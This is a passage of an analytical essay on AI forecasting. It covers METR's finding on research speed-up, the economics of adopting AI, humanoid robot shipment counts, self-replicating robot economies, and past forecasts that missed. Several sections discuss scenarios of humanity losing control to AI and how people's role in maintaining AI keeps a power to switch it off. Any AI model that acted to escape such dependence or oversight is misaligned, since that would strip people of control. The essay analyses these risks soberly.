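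Outsiders can't properly check this result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI contributed less than METR thinks, and progress could slow when spending slows.

Mowshowitz says the finding puts the world several months ahead of *AI 2027*, while Naam says the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can do more than a hundredfold. The two are measuring different things. A researcher who supervises twenty agents, each reliable for only a quarter of an hour, might still do far more work than she could alone. AI could therefore speed up research considerably while people continue to direct it.

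After METR's assessment, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, the Swedish news site Omni reported in *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. He gave no probability, which makes his warning hard to score later. The warning also goes well beyond what METR measured, because faster research at one company does not show that institutions have delegated their decisions to AI, or that they would be unable to take those decisions back.

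### Why capability does not settle adoption

A system that completes week-long tasks half the time may be of little use to an employer. Suppose a firm gives it ten jobs that would each take an employee five days, and it gets five right. If someone needs a day to check each job and then redoes the failures, the firm spends 10 days on checking and 25 on redoing, or 35 days instead of 50. If each check takes three days, the total is 55 days and the firm would do better without AI. Whether adopting AI is worthwhile depends on how often the system succeeds at that firm's jobs and how easily staff can tell when it has failed, neither of which the time horizon measures.

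Employers also have to connect old records to new software and decide who is liable for mistakes. These tasks help explain why most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity.

Adoption can also run ahead of capability, as it did for the accountants, whose program would have scored nothing on METR's tests.

### How many robots there are

Most forecasts that machines will do nearly all work assume capable robots as well as capable software. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, has counted industrial robots for three decades. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories had 5 million of them in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and IFR expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. These robots are mostly arms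 that weld, lift or assemble in a fixed place. IFR also counted almost 250,000 sales of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses and hospitals, up 24%.

*Humanoid* robots are shaped like people, so in principle they could take over jobs in places built for people, but they are still rare. In its first count, IFR found that about 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect training data, and carmakers were testing at most a few dozen in any one plant. The market research firm Omdia put 2025 shipments at about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026), but IFR's count excludes consumer and military robots.

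Counts for 2026 differ even more. For the first half of the year, one firm counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide, another more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Counterpoint Research's series is the most useful recent one because it also records what buyers use the robots for. The firm counted more than 38,000 humanoids in the first three quarters, according to the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

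Few of these robots replace workers. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, and only 18% to manufacturing and warehouses, according to Counterpoint Research. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that theme parks, shops and reception desks drove the growth in the third quarter, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept. Total shipments are therefore a poor guide to how much factory and warehouse work robots will take over.

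### From 100,000 humanoids to a billion

Investment banks have produced the boldest long-range forecasts. RBC Capital Markets projects a humanoid market of $9 trillion by 2050, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). The bank can profit when clients buy robot companies' shares. Its figure is a "total addressable market", meaning what companies could earn if every plausible customer bought, so it isn't a forecast of how many robots will be at work. If the $9 trillion were a single year's sales, it would equal 450 million robots at $20,000 each, or 150 million at $60,000.

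In 2025 another bank, Morgan Stanley, forecast more than a billion humanoids in use by 2050. Gizmochina (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects the total to pass 100,000 by 2027. Growing from 100,000 to a billion would be a 10,000-fold increase, or a little more than 13 doublings. The table shows how long that would take.

| The number of humanoids doubles every | Years to reach one billion | Year reached, starting in 2027 |
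|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 | 2040 |
| 2 years | 27 | 2054 |
| 8 years (the recent pace for industrial robots) | 106 | 2133 |

The result depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting number, because starting with 200,000 robots would remove only one doubling. To reach a billion by 2050, the number of robots would have to double about every 21 months for 23 years. Forecasts for the next few years show faster growth. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that annual shipments will nearly double each year and pass 510,000 by 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million that year.

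Several things could stop this growth long before there are a billion humanoids. At one doubling a year, factories would have to make about 500 million in the final year, compared with the roughly 90 million motor vehicles the world makes annually. If each robot lasted five years, maintaining a total of a billion would then take 200 million replacements a year. Some parts do not yet have a supply chain. Elon Musk has said this of nearly every component in Tesla's Optimus robot, according to the Bulgarian site Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Demand could also run out, since the number of theme parks is limited and further growth depends on robots doing useful work at a price employers will pay.

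### Robots that build robots

Growth could be much faster if robots made more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, describe how this might happen once AI can do all mental work. At first, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with present-day physical technology, such an economy could copy itself about once a year, and faster after that.

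One doubling a year matches the pace in the table's first row, but here the builders' own output would sustain the growth, so it wouldn't depend on orders from theme parks. The scenario assumes that robots can take over essentially every step, including mining, chipmaking and repairs. If people still had to do 5% of the work, the same workforce could support about 20 times as much output. After that, growth would slow unless robots took over the remaining tasks too.

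Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that humanoids will soon manage those last tasks. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies are trying to teach robots to use their hands mainly by showing them videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and videos don't record what they sense. He adds that large walking robots are dangerous to stand near, because they use a lot of energy to stay upright and can hurt someone if they fall. Brooks has a commercial interest too, because his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

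His argument applies more to delicate work than to simple work. IT之家 reports that Galbot, a Chinese company, has moved a pharmacy robot project from a trial to daily operation. Better touch sensors could also provide the missing data. But reliability is a separate obstacle, even for simple jobs. A robot that grips correctly 99% of the time will fail about ten times in a shift of 1,000 items, and somebody has to deal with each failure. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) lists reliability, speed, maintenance costs and human-level dexterity among the things humanoids must still prove.

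### While AI needs human hands

Robots matter to human dependence on AI because AI can't yet maintain itself. People mine the metals, run the chip factories, repair the power lines and replace broken parts in data centres. As long as AI systems need people for this work, the dependence is mutual, and the workers have some power to stop them. This weakens the argument that employers and governments will soon have no reason to care what people want.

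The workers' power depends on how quickly the machines would fail without them. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it untouched for two years. Only a few servers failed, so a well-designed data centre might keep running for a long time after its technicians walked out, but a strike at the power station that supplied it would stop it much sooner.

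Mutual dependence also protects people less if they can no longer manage without AI. If AI ran an island's water supply, hospital and port, and twenty engineers kept its computers going, the engineers could switch everything off, but their families would then have no clean water. They would be in a much stronger position if the islanders could still run the pumps by hand.

People can also be indispensable without making any decisions. In the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, the economy needs people everywhere for physical work, but AI decides what they do. Workers could still strike for higher pay, and perhaps for a say in how the work is run, but only if they could organise. The number of humanoid robots is a poor measure of when AI would stop needing people, because a few hundred thousand robots that could repair power lines and chipmaking machines would matter more than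 a billion that could only carry boxes.

### Predictions that missed in both directions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. They could not in 1985, and robots still can't. In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, described a world in 2050 where machines rule and people serve them. Nobody can show that forecast to be wrong yet, and forecasters take little risk when they choose a date so far away.

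Famous mistakes are a biased sample of forecasts, since people remember them partly because they failed. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected a fairer sample of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away, whatever decade they were writing in, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'. This is a good reason to distrust any single date, including one that fits the current trend.

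More recently, trend forecasts of AI's abilities have tended to be too low. One research team used data up to April 2026 to predict the length of tasks that AI models could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that they could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. By September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the figure for Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test, but even the low end of the plausible range was eight minutes.

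Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments have been both too low and too high. Omdia (2024) expected shipments to pass 10,000 by 2027 and reach 38,000 in 2030, but they passed 10,000 in 2025 by Omdia's own count and 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026 by Counterpoint's. TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026), published in April, forecast growth that already looks far too slow, since worldwide shipments rose by nearly 300% in the first half of the year. But Bank of America's estimate of 90,000 for 2026 looks much too high. On Counterpoint's figures, makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter to reach it, more than three times as many as in the third.

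Driverless cars are further along than humanoid robots. In 2016 John Zimmer, then president of the taxi app Lyft, predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In 2019 Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both were badly wrong about adoption, but Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in several American cities.

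Those cities still have plenty of people who can drive if the driverless cars fail. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service. This was only a nuisance for passengers and for the traffic behind the stopped cars.
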